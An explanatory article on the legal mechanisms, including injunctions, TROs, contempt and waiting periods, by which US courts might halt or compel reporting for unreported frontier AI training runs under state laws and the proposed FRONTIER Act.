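# Injunctions and court-ordered halts of unreported frontier AI training runs

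## Training runs, reporting duties and the orders a court can give

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers make one through a frontier training run, which takes weeks or months of computation on many thousands of specialised chips. Lawmakers often define such a run as one that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the companies behind these runs to publish or file information about themselves and their models, and a bill in Congress would require this nationally. The penalty in California and New York for failing to report is a fine. A court can also issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, backed by punishment for disobedience. An unsettled question in AI policy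 is whether a reporting law should let a government agency quickly seek an injunction to stop the training or release of a model whose developer never reported.

### From pretraining to release

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in text, code or images, and software adjusts the weights so that each prediction would have been slightly better. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned a lot about the world but follows instructions poorly.

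In post-training, engineers make a model useful by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, a grader scores the attempt, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Much of a model's skill at long, independent work comes from post-training, so an ability that worries a regulator may appear only late in the process.

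California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model. New York's legislature adopted the same rule in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A developer can therefore cross the threshold by training an older model further, and there may be no single day on which a new run visibly begins.

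Internal use usually comes next. The developer's staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor, sometimes for months before any customer sees it. The last stage is release, or "deployment" in the California and New York statutes, which define it as making the model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under this definition, a company that keeps a finished model for its own staff has not deployed it, however heavily they use it.

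Throughout training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other data needed to resume from the same point. Developers do this because some of the thousands of chips will fail, and without a saved copy one fault could wipe out weeks of work. Checkpoints also make a run easy to pause. An engineer saves one and stops the job, and training can later resume from it, losing at most the work done since the last save. The developer mainly loses time during a pause, as the chips stand idle or do other work and competitors keep going.

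A judge can therefore stop a run without destroying it. But a stopped run leaves its developer with a partly trained model that may already work quite well. Staff can copy a late checkpoint, test it, fine-tune it or use it inside the company, and an order that forbids only further pretraining would not prevent any of this.

### What developers must report, and when

As of December 5, 2026, no AI law in force in the United States requires a developer to file anything with a government before starting a frontier training run. California's law, which took effect in January, is the only one of the three state laws in force, and its duties apply at other times.

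A developer's main reporting duty is to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A "large" developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage.

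Other Californian duties can apply while a model is still in training or in internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also maintain a published safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but starting another training run does not trigger a new filing.

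New York comes closer to imposing a duty before training. Once its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*). *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, from Cybersecurity Law Report, interprets this as a filing that developers owe before development begins. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

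That filing, however, covers only the developer's names and addresses, its principal owners and three contact people. The statute does not require it to include the size, start date or location of a planned run, or any safety test. The developer renews the filing every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a model changes owner, so one filing can cover every run until the next renewal. Because the duty applies only to large developers, a well-funded newcomer with little revenue could train a frontier model without having to file.

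Illinois will require disclosure statements too, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that this duty also begins on January 1, 2027, and that the duties to keep a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

The federal government once collected reports about training itself. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Department of Commerce to require them "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing certain powerful models, or showing an intent to develop them. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) says the reports had to cover training and its security, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also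 quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, who said companies had to share information "every time they train a new large language model". The department published almost no detail about how the reporting worked, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Congress has not replaced it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would create a national registration duty much like New York's, with yearly renewal. The bill has been in committee since July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Members of the next Congress want stronger rules, but any such law would have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) points out. In New York, a proposed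 second RAISE Act would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models and might limit the companies' computing resources, according to Fox-Sowell's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

The remedy depends a good deal on which kind of report is missing. A registration form gives an agency a person to contact. A notice for each run could also give it the run's size and location and the developer's safety plans. If only a registration form is missing, a judge may well doubt that the run must be stopped to get it.

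### From a fine to contempt

A civil fine is the mildest tool, and usually a slow one. In California, only the attorney general can sue for one, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's attorney general set up an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a missing disclosure statement, the state's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can itself impose a fine of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing.

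Neither California's nor New York's penalty section mentions an injunction. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* lists injunctive relief among New York's remedies, but the enacted text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* provides only for penalties. The FRONTIER Act would let the US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, sue for an injunction "ensuring compliance".

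A compliance injunction orders the developer to file the missing report, and training can continue in the meantime. A halt order suspends the training, release or internal use of the model. A judge could in principle issue either kind of order as a temporary, preliminary or permanent injunction. These terms describe when in a lawsuit the judge acts and how long the order lasts.

The process always starts with the government's lawyers filing a lawsuit and asking for the order. In a state case, the attorney general normally does this, while a federal agency usually needs the Department of Justice to go to court on its behalf. A single trial judge decides whether to grant the order.

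The fastest order is the temporary restraining order, or TRO. A judge can grant one within days or even hours, based mostly on written statements, to keep matters from getting worse until there is time for a hearing. If even a short delay would do serious harm, the judge can act before hearing from the other side. Federal procedure limits orders issued this way to 14 days, with an extension of the same length if the judge finds good cause.

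A court issues a preliminary injunction after the developer has received notice and had a chance to respond. The judge weighs, among other things, who is likely to win and what each side stands to lose. The order, if granted, lasts until the case ends, which can take many months. The losing side can appeal at once, but the order normally stays in force during the appeal unless a court suspends it. Because a lawsuit can easily outlast a training run, the ruling on the preliminary injunction will often decide in practice whether the run goes ahead.

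A court can issue a permanent injunction after a final decision that the developer broke the law. Despite the name, a judge can later change or lift it. It would rarely come in time to stop the run that started the dispute, though it could apply to the developer's next one.

Courts enforce all these orders through contempt. If the developer disobeys, the government can ask the judge to impose daily fines until it complies, or to jail people responsible for the disobedience. The judge can also punish disobedience that has already ended. Daily contempt fines can take account of the company's wealth, whereas a reporting statute fixes its penalties in advance. So even a compliance injunction, which doesn't halt the training run, can make failing to report much more expensive than New York's $1,000 a day.

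### The 90-day run

Suppose a law requires a developer to file a report before each frontier run, stating the run's size and location and including a safety plan. No American law now requires that much. A large developer files nothing and starts a run that will last 90 days and use 3 × 10^26 operations at a steady pace. On day 30, an employee tells the agency. The run has just passed 10^26 operations, 60 days remain, and the developer has a series of checkpoints.

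At New York's daily rate, the fine for the whole run would be $90,000. At the FRONTIER Act's rate of $10,000 a day for a missing registration, it would be $900,000. Either sum is small compared with the cost of the computing, and the agency might not collect it until the model was finished.

A judge might issue a compliance injunction ordering the developer to file the report by day 35. If the developer obeys, the agency has the report with 55 days of training left, and the developer has lost no training time. If it does not, contempt fines begin while training continues.

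A halt order would delay the run. Suppose the judge grants a TRO without hearing the developer, and training stops at the end of day 32. The order expires after 14 days, and the judge then refuses a preliminary injunction. The developer resumes from its last checkpoint and finishes on day 104 instead of day 90. Had the judge granted the injunction, the run could have stayed paused until the case ended.

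The developer can also end the violation more simply by filing the late report on day 33, which lawyers call a cure. Unless the law gives the agency time to read the report before training may resume, filing removes most of the grounds for the halt, and the emergency order has obtained a report that a compliance injunction might have produced a few days later.

To halt an unreported training run, the agency will normally have to persuade a judge that letting the run continue threatens serious harm. But much of the information it would need, such as the model's size, its abilities and the precautions around it, would have been in the report that the developer never filed.

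## What the law must forbid before a judge can stop a run

To obtain an injunction, a government's lawyers must identify unlawful conduct that the order would end. In a reporting law, the wording determines what that conduct is. Suppose a statute says that a developer shall file a report within 30 days of starting a frontier run. A developer that misses the deadline breaks the law by not filing, but its training remains lawful, so the appropriate order is a compliance injunction, which would require it to file. If the statute instead says that no developer may train a frontier model until it has filed, training without the report is itself illegal, and a judge can order it to stop. Ordinary business law contains both kinds of rule, since a company that is late with its tax return may keep trading but a restaurant may not open without a licence.

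The wording matters because courts are supposed to fit the order to the violation. In *Califano v. Yamasaki*, a 1979 case about Social Security payments, the US Supreme Court said that an injunction should burden the defendant no more than necessary to give the plaintiff complete relief. A developer required only to file a report would cite this rule to argue that the government is entitled to a report, so an order to file one is complete relief. Some statutes, including the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to collect reports on AI training, let a court either forbid the acts that break the law or enforce compliance with it.

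### Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act

Representative Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9925, is still before two House committees. LegiScan lists six sponsors, three from each party. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to add language on containing models and vote on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committee approval would not have guaranteed a vote of the full House. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, and none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

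Section 4 contains the bill's general reporting duties, and subsection (j) allows an injunction "ensuring compliance" with any of them. The order a judge could issue under it depends on which duty the developer has broken.

| Duty in section 4 | When it falls due | Order that would ensure compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer first counts as large, if later | Write, publish and follow a framework |
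| Transparency report | Before or at release | Publish the report, or hold back the release until it is out |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Send the summary |
| Critical safety incident report | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Send the report |
| Disclosure statement | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | File the statement, or stop until it is filed |

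Only the last duty applies to training. Subsection (k) words it as a ban on unregistered development, much as New York's law does. Because (k) is part of section 4, an injunction under (j) can enforce it. An unregistered developer can comply with (k) either by filing or by stopping, so on the plain words of the two subsections, a judge could order it to stop until it files.

A developer's lawyers would answer that (k) has its own penalty clause, which sets a fine of $10,000 a day and does not mention an injunction. Courts often hold that a specific provision displaces a general one. Subsection (j) sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating anything in section 4, and the $10,000 fine in (k) would be pointless unless it replaced that larger penalty. The lawyers would argue that (k) replaces the injunction too.

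The government's argument is stronger. The two fines conflict, so only one can apply, but a fine and an injunction can both apply, and nothing in (k) makes the fine the only remedy. Still, no court has interpreted these words, and a judge in an emergency hearing might be reluctant to stop a very expensive run based on an inference from two subsections. The drafters could settle the question by adding to (k) that a court may order a developer to suspend any activity the subsection forbids.

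Section 8 of the bill would make such a halt harder to win. It lets the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on that ground. Justice Department lawyers seeking a halt under section 4 would therefore have to rely on the missing form and avoid arguing the danger most likely to persuade a judge.

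Even a successful halt would apply narrowly, because the federal disclosure statement, like New York's, registers developers rather than individual runs. The Department of Commerce would publish a list of the companies that had filed, as New York's AI office must under state law. Outsiders could easily notice a missing name, but could not tell from the list whether a registered company had an undisclosed run. The ban would mainly affect large developers that refused to register or let their registration lapse.

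A new developer might finish its first frontier training run before it has to register. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts a developer as large if it has at least started training a frontier model and, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The developer then has 90 days to register, which could cover the whole run if it already met the financial thresholds when training began.

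Subsection (k) makes paying the registration fee, like filing the statement, a condition of developing a frontier model. Read literally, it would let the government ask a court to stop a run over an unpaid fee. Few judges would agree, and they might also be reluctant to stop a run over a missing list of names and addresses.

### Borrowing an injunction from general business law

California's SB 53 contains neither a ban on training without a report nor an injunction clause, and a halt requires both. The penalty section, as reproduced by Public.Law, applies fines only to large developers, so it sets no penalty for a smaller developer that fails to publish its transparency report.

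California's Unfair Competition Law could fill part of the gap. This older statute, beginning at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, covers any unlawful business practice and lets a court forbid the practice at the request of the attorney general or certain local prosecutors. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), the California Supreme Court explained that the statute works by "borrowing" violations of other laws, which a plaintiff can then challenge as unfair competition. Its remedies add to those in other statutes unless the legislature expressly says otherwise.

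Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, but the statute does not state that fines are the only remedy, so an injunction is probably available. A developer could object that the legislature deliberately chose modest fines and a single enforcer, and that a local prosecutor should not be able to get around that choice. But *Cel-Tech* holds that a borrowed claim fails only where another law permits the conduct or bars the claim, and a statute's silence about other remedies does neither.

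An Unfair Competition Law claim based on SB 53 could not stop a training run, because training a model without telling anyone does not violate SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law supplies the remedy, but the borrowed statute determines what is unlawful. A Californian developer does violate SB 53 if it releases a new frontier model without a transparency report, so a judge could hold back the release until the report appeared.

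New York has the reverse arrangement. From January 1, the state will have a ban, in section 1428 of the amended RAISE Act, but no injunction clause. The version the legislature first passed allowed injunctions and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The 2026 amendments lowered the fines and removed the injunctions.

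New York's attorney general could use two general statutes. One is section 349 of the General Business Law, which the state recently extended from deceptive practices to "unfair" and "abusive" ones. Mondaq's *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act Expanding State Enforcement Power* explains that only she can enforce the new prohibitions, and that she may seek injunctions. She must normally give a company ten days to explain why she should not sue. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* notes an exception where she seeks preliminary relief and finds that advance notice is not in the public interest. She could therefore move quickly against a run, but she would still have to show that training without a registration form is unfair, abusive or deceptive. An unfair practice under this law is one likely to cause substantial injury, which a missing form alone would hardly prove.

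The other statute, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, suits the case better. It lets the attorney general ask a court to stop "persistent fraud or illegality" in the conduct of a business, and defines persistence to include continuing an illegal act. She would not need to prove deception or injury to a consumer. If section 1428 makes unregistered development illegal, a run that continues for weeks without a statement looks like persistent illegality.

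The developer would reply that the legislature considered an injunction for the RAISE Act and took it out. This is a serious argument, since courts do look at what a legislature removed. But under section 1424 in the New York State Senate text, the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and section 63(12) long predates the act. The better reading is that the legislature declined to create a new injunction power and left the existing one in place.

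A New York judge's power to stop a training run may depend on where the run takes place. The ban applies to developing, deploying or operating a model "in whole or in part in New York state". If the chips are in Texas and the engineers are in California, the developer may not be training anything in New York. A New York court could keep the finished model out of the state, but it would have a weaker basis for stopping the run.

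The ban could become more useful without new legislation. Under Section 1428, the disclosure statement must contain all the information the state's AI office requires, and a separate section lets the office consider further reporting requirements. The office could try to require each developer to list its current and planned frontier runs, so that starting an unlisted one would be a material change that required a new filing. Developers would surely argue that the statute's list of names, owners and contacts limits what the office may ask for. If the office won, New York would prohibit developers from training unless they reported each run.

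The FRONTIER Act would probably close this route. Section 9 would stop states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in matters such as risk disclosure, and it expressly covers some registration requirements. States could keep their general business laws, but New York's attorney general could no longer base a case under them on a RAISE Act violation.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed safety duties on AI developers and let the attorney general sue for an injunction. Before starting to train a model that would use more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, build in the ability to shut the model down, publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the attorney general. Because these duties applied before training began,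 a judge could have treated a run without a protocol as unlawful from its first day. Early drafts also listed deletion of the model and its weights among the orders a court could make. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their actual uses.

### Mergers and chemicals

In 1976 Congress passed two laws, both still in use, that require companies to notify the government before they act. One, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. The agencies use the time to decide whether to challenge the deal.

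Under title 15 of the US Code, section 18a(g)(2), if a company has not substantially complied with the merger notification requirement, a court may order it to comply and may grant other equitable relief, such as an injunction. The court must also extend the waiting period until the company has substantially complied, which keeps the merger on hold even if the judge thinks the deal looks harmless. A reporting law for AI could copy this mechanism for training runs.

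The mechanism depends on the government acting before the deal closes, as Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business shows. In early 2016, Toshiba needed money quickly after an accounting scandal, and Canon paid about $6.1 billion for the business. According to the Justice Department, the companies used a shell company so that Canon could pay before notifying the agencies and waiting. The department sued in June 2019 and settled at the same time for $2.5 million from each company. By then the deal had closed, and Canon kept the business. A court would likewise be too late to halt a finished training run, although it could still restrict how the developer used the model.

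The Toxic Substances Control Act deals with that later stage too. Section 2604 of title 15 bars a company from manufacturing a new chemical, or making an existing one for what regulators have designated a "significant new use", without notifying the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days in advance. Since 2016, the company has also had to wait for the agency to review the notice and decide on the risk.

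Section 2616 gives courts separate powers to restrain what the notice section prohibits and to compel what the act requires. The government can also ask a court to seize chemicals that a company made in violation of the act. Another section forbids anyone to use a chemical commercially if they know, or have reason to know, that its maker broke the notice rule. No American AI law has an equivalent rule, which would cover the weights from an unreported run, including late checkpoints, so that a developer could not escape the law by finishing the run early.

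The government tried to enforce such a law against Inhance Technologies, which treats plastic containers with fluorine gas to make them less permeable. The treatment can create PFAS, a family of long-lasting and in some cases toxic chemicals. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency had issued a rule requiring companies to notify it before making certain PFAS. On December 19, 2022, the Justice Department sued Inhance in federal court in Pennsylvania for making these PFAS without filing a notice, and asked the court to stop it. Inhance filed its notices 11 days later and kept treating containers while the agency reviewed the notices.

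In December 2023 the agency completed its review and ordered Inhance to stop producing the chemicals. The company appealed, and in March 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out the orders. It held that the agency could not treat the process as a "new" use because Inhance had been fluorinating containers for decades. More than a year after the government went to court, the case depended on whether the company had ever been required to give notice.

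AI developers could make similar arguments. A company that extends an older model with months of reinforcement learning could dispute how many operations count towards the 10^26 threshold, or when it crossed that threshold. It could also dispute whether it counts as "large". To halt a run quickly, a government needs a trigger it can prove from a few records, such as the number of chips and the hours they ran, and a ban that clearly applies once the number of operations passes the limit.

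### The problem of cure

In the government's view, filing late did not make Inhance's production lawful, because the chemicals law requires a completed review as well as a notice. The AI registration laws require no review. Once a developer files the disclosure statement New York requires, or files the FRONTIER Act's statement and pays its fee, it may develop frontier models again. The government can still collect a fine for the days the developer was late, but an injunction governs future conduct, and the developer is now obeying the law.

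In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), the Supreme Court said that a judge can still issue an injunction after a defendant stops breaking the law if there is a real danger that the violation will recur. This helps little against a developer that has just registered, because its registration will normally not be due for renewal until long after the run has ended.

In the example of the 90-day run, training stopped at the end of day 32. If the missing document was only a registration form, the developer could file it on day 33, resume training on day 34, and finish on day 91, one day late. The agency would have brought an emergency lawsuit to get the names of three contact people, who presumably worked for the developer.

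A waiting period changes the result. If the law barred training until 30 days after a complete filing, as merger law bars closing a deal, the developer that filed on day 33 could resume on day 64 and would finish on day 121. With the 90-day period in the chemicals law, it would finish on day 181. A developer that filed early enough before its planned start would lose no time. The law would also need to start the period only when the report is complete, or a developer could start it with a nearly empty one.

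A simple halt, which ends when the developer files its report, has some advantages. A judge may be more willing to order one because the developer can prevent further losses by filing. If the report contains the run's size, its location and the safety plan, the government also gets the information the law was meant to produce. And a halt that ends on filing keeps a reporting law from becoming a licensing system, in which the agency decides who may train. A fixed waiting period does not create a licensing system either, as long as training may begin when the period ends, whatever the agency thinks of the report. The chemicals law does create one, because the company must wait for the agency's decision.

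A halt should continue after the filing for as long as the agency needs to review it. Thirty days would give staff time to study a safety plan, question the developer and, if they found a serious danger, go back to court with evidence. They would need less time to review a registration form.

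## What a judge must be shown

Even if a law forbids training without a report, and a developer has plainly broken it, a federal judge may refuse to stop the run. An injunction is a discretionary remedy, and whoever wants a preliminary one normally has to pass a four-part test. The standard version comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar. The plaintiff must show that:

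1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm if the judge does not act now;
3. the balance of hardships favours it;
4. an injunction would be in the public interest.

Judges use much the same test for a TRO. For a permanent injunction, the plaintiff must actually have won.

In *Winter*, the Navy was running 14 training exercises off southern California with sonar that can injure or disturb whales and dolphins. Federal law requires an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of likely effects, before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. The Navy had written a shorter, 293-page assessment and concluded that it did not need the full study. A trial judge thought it probably did need one, but she let the exercises continue under six restrictions. One required the Navy to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came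 within 2,200 yards.

The Navy challenged two of the restrictions, and the Supreme Court threw both out. The lower courts had reasoned that a plaintiff with a strong legal case needs to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the harm must be likely. He then decided the case on the last two parts of the test, finding that even if the sonar did hurt animals, the Navy's need for trained crews plainly outweighed that harm. *Dangerous Waters*, an article on environmental litigation, reads the decision narrowly, as a ruling about that balance. For an agency trying to stop a training run, though, the requirement that harm be likely may be the bigger obstacle, because most experts would call the worst harms from AI possible rather than likely.

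Before *Winter*, courts in the western states used a sliding scale, on which a strong showing on one part of the test could make up for a weak showing on another. In an earlier sonar case, a judge used that scale in 2006 to issue a TRO against a Navy exercise near Hawaii. The Navy settled and agreed to extra precautions, including keeping its sonar at least 25 nautical miles from a marine monument, according to Lightbody's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2009). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, wanted to keep the sliding scale. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has kept part of it. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), it held that a plaintiff who raises serious legal questions can win an injunction if the hardships tip sharply its way and it shows that irreparable harm is likely. An agency suing there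 could therefore win with an uncertain legal case, but it would still need to show more than a speculative harm.

### Agencies after *Starbucks*

For decades, some courts made it easier for agencies to get injunctions because agencies sue on the public's behalf. In *United States v. Nutri-Cology* (1992), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that when Congress passes a statute, it implicitly finds that violations harm the public. An agency that showed it would probably win therefore did not have to prove irreparable harm separately. Under that rule, an agency seeking to halt a training run could have established much of what it needed to show by proving that the developer had not filed a required report.

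*Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) put such shortcuts in doubt. Starbucks had fired seven workers in Memphis who had been trying to form a union and had let television crews into their store after hours. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears such disputes, asked a judge to have them reinstated while it considered their case. In 2021, the board's cases took an average of 286 days to go from a complaint to a first decision or settlement, and the board took another 305 days to issue its order, according to a Harvard Law Review comment, *Labor Law — National Labor Relations Board — Deference* (2024).

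The National Labor Relations Act lets a judge grant whatever temporary relief seems "just and proper". In the Starbucks case, the trial judge and the appeals court asked only whether they had reasonable cause to think the company had broken the law and whether an order would be just and proper. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this was too lenient. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that courts presume the usual four-part test for injunctions applies, and that nothing in the statute's text overcame that presumption. He also refused to defer to the National Labor Relations Board's preliminary view of the facts and the law, which he called a "convenient litigating position". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented on deference, noting that the board had received nearly 20,000 charges in 2023 and authorised only 14 requests for injunctions.

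Likewise, if an AI agency's staff told a judge that a run was dangerous, the judge would examine their evidence instead of deferring to their expertise. *Labor Law — National Labor Relations Board — Deference* argues that courts can still give weight to a ruling by an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside an agency, because it is more than the opinion of the agency's lawyers. An AI agency could therefore strengthen its case by holding a hearing before going to court, but training would continue in the meantime.

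The stricter test may matter less than it seems. Research cited in the same comment found that, before *Starbucks*, courts refused around 30 per cent of the board's requests under the four-part test and nearly half under the lenient one. The board may have chosen its cases more carefully in courts that used the stricter test. Even so, a well-prepared agency seems able to pass it.

Since *Starbucks*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has both won and lost. Trial judges blocked Tapestry's purchase of Capri in October 2024 and Kroger's purchase of Albertsons that December, but another judge let Tempur Sealy buy Mattress Firm in January 2025. The leading appeal is the Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), about Microsoft's $68.7 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Microsoft argued that *Starbucks* applied to the FTC too, while the FTC relied on the court's more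 lenient approach under the commission's own statute. The FTC lost because its evidence did not raise even "serious questions" about whether the merger would harm competition, so a stricter test could not have changed the result. These few cases do not show whether injunctions are now harder for agencies to get.

### Whether a statute can bind the judge

Congress can excuse an agency from parts of the test, but courts expect it to say so plainly. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), which concerned a wartime price-control law. Under that law, once the government showed that a business had broken the rules, "a permanent or temporary injunction, restraining order, or other order shall be granted".

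Government investigators checked seven of the 107 departments in Hecht's Washington store. They found some 3,700 sales above the legal maximum price, with overcharges of about $4,600. Hecht had also violated reporting rules by leaving about 400 items out of its filings, and it had no proper records for over 300. But the store had tried hard to comply, corrected its mistakes at once and enlarged its price-control office to 28 people. The trial judge thought an injunction would achieve nothing and refused one.

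In Hecht Co. v. Bowles, the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that the word "shall" left the judge no choice but to grant an injunction. The statute also allowed some "other order", which implied a choice, and judges had decided for centuries whether an injunction suited the case before them. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that Congress would have made an "unequivocal statement" if it had wanted to break with that tradition. He added that judges should use their discretion with the law's large objectives in mind. A developer that accidentally files late and corrects the mistake would resemble Hecht, but one that hides a run would not.

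In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), by contrast, the Supreme Court found that Congress had left no room for discretion. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had nearly finished a dam that would have destroyed the only known habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. The Endangered Species Act required agencies to make sure that their projects did not jeopardise an endangered species. Congress had spent more than $100 million on the dam, but the Court held that it had to stop. It did not rely on a special injunction clause. Congress had already put endangered species first, and no other remedy could save the fish. (Congress later exempted the dam, which went into operation.)

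*Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982) is closer to an unreported run. During training off Puerto Rico, Navy aircraft sometimes missed their targets and dropped bombs in the sea. This was illegal because the Navy lacked the permit required by the water pollution law. The trial judge found that the bombs were not harming the water. He ordered the Navy to apply for a permit and let it keep training, and the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so. The Court reasoned that the law's purpose was clean water, and that an order to apply for a permit, along with the threat of fines, could serve that purpose without a halt.

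A developer that failed to report a training run could argue that its case resembles Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo, where the Supreme Court held that a judge could let the Navy continue bombing exercises while it sought the permit it lacked. The agency would need to explain why its case is more like TVA v. Hill, where the Court stopped a dam because completing it would have violated the Endangered Species Act. It could do so if the statute's purpose were review before training, because a report that arrives after the model is finished cannot serve that purpose. Merger law's waiting period exists to allow review before a deal closes, whereas a bare registration form has no comparable purpose.

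In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court explained that judges may choose one lawful way of enforcing a statute over another, but may not decide that the statute is better left unenforced. A judge who thinks the reporting duty pointless could therefore choose a compliance injunction over a halt, but could not excuse the developer from reporting.

The Defense Production Act raises the same issue, because its injunction clause closely follows the one in *Hecht*. Section 4556 of title 50 of the U.S. Code says that an injunction, restraining order or other order "shall be granted without bond" once the president shows a violation. Congress passed the act in 1950, six years after *Hecht*, and courts usually assume that lawmakers who reuse a phrase accept the meaning judges have given it. The clause now allows some other order "with or without" an injunction,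 which makes it even clearer that the judge has a choice.

According to Bullock and colleagues, President Biden's requirement to report AI training appears to have rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a power to obtain information that the Commerce Department had mostly used to survey defence industries. If a future president revived the requirement, a developer that ignored it would be violating a duty to answer questions. A judge could order the developer to answer, but the word "shall" in the act would not require the judge to halt the developer's training run.

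The act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the 2019 renewal ran until September 2025. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the power to obtain information lasts for two years after the act lapses. The injunction clause has no such extension, although it preserves lawsuits over violations that came before the lapse. During those two years, the government might therefore be entitled to a report but unable to use this clause to obtain it.

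### Whether a missing report is irreparable harm

The second part of the test is the hardest for an agency. The agency can easily show that the developer filed nothing, but it must also identify a harm that nobody can repair later. The environmental cases are the best guide because the defendants in them, like a developer that doesn't report a training run, failed to provide information.

In *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987), two Alaska Native villages objected that the government had sold offshore oil leases without properly studying the effect on local hunting and fishing. The Ninth Circuit presumed that this failure caused irreparable harm, and the Supreme Court rejected the presumption. The trial judge had found that exploration would not significantly restrict hunting and fishing, and the oil companies would have lost about $70 million they had committed to that summer's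 exploration if it had been halted. But the Court added that environmental damage is often permanent, so an injunction will usually be justified if such damage is sufficiently likely.

*Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) extended this to permanent injunctions. The Agriculture Department had approved a genetically engineered alfalfa without an environmental impact statement. A trial judge cancelled the approval and also banned almost all new planting until the department finished the study. The Supreme Court struck down the ban. It held that a missing study does not create a presumption in favour of an injunction, and that cancelling the approval had already made planting unlawful again.

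*Rondeau v. Mosinee Paper Corp.* (1975), a securities case, is an even closer parallel to a failure to report a training run. Francis Rondeau bought more than 5 per cent of a paper company and filed the required disclosure about three months late. An appeals court barred him from voting some of his shares for five years. The Supreme Court reversed because he had since filed and the company had not shown that the delay caused irreparable harm.

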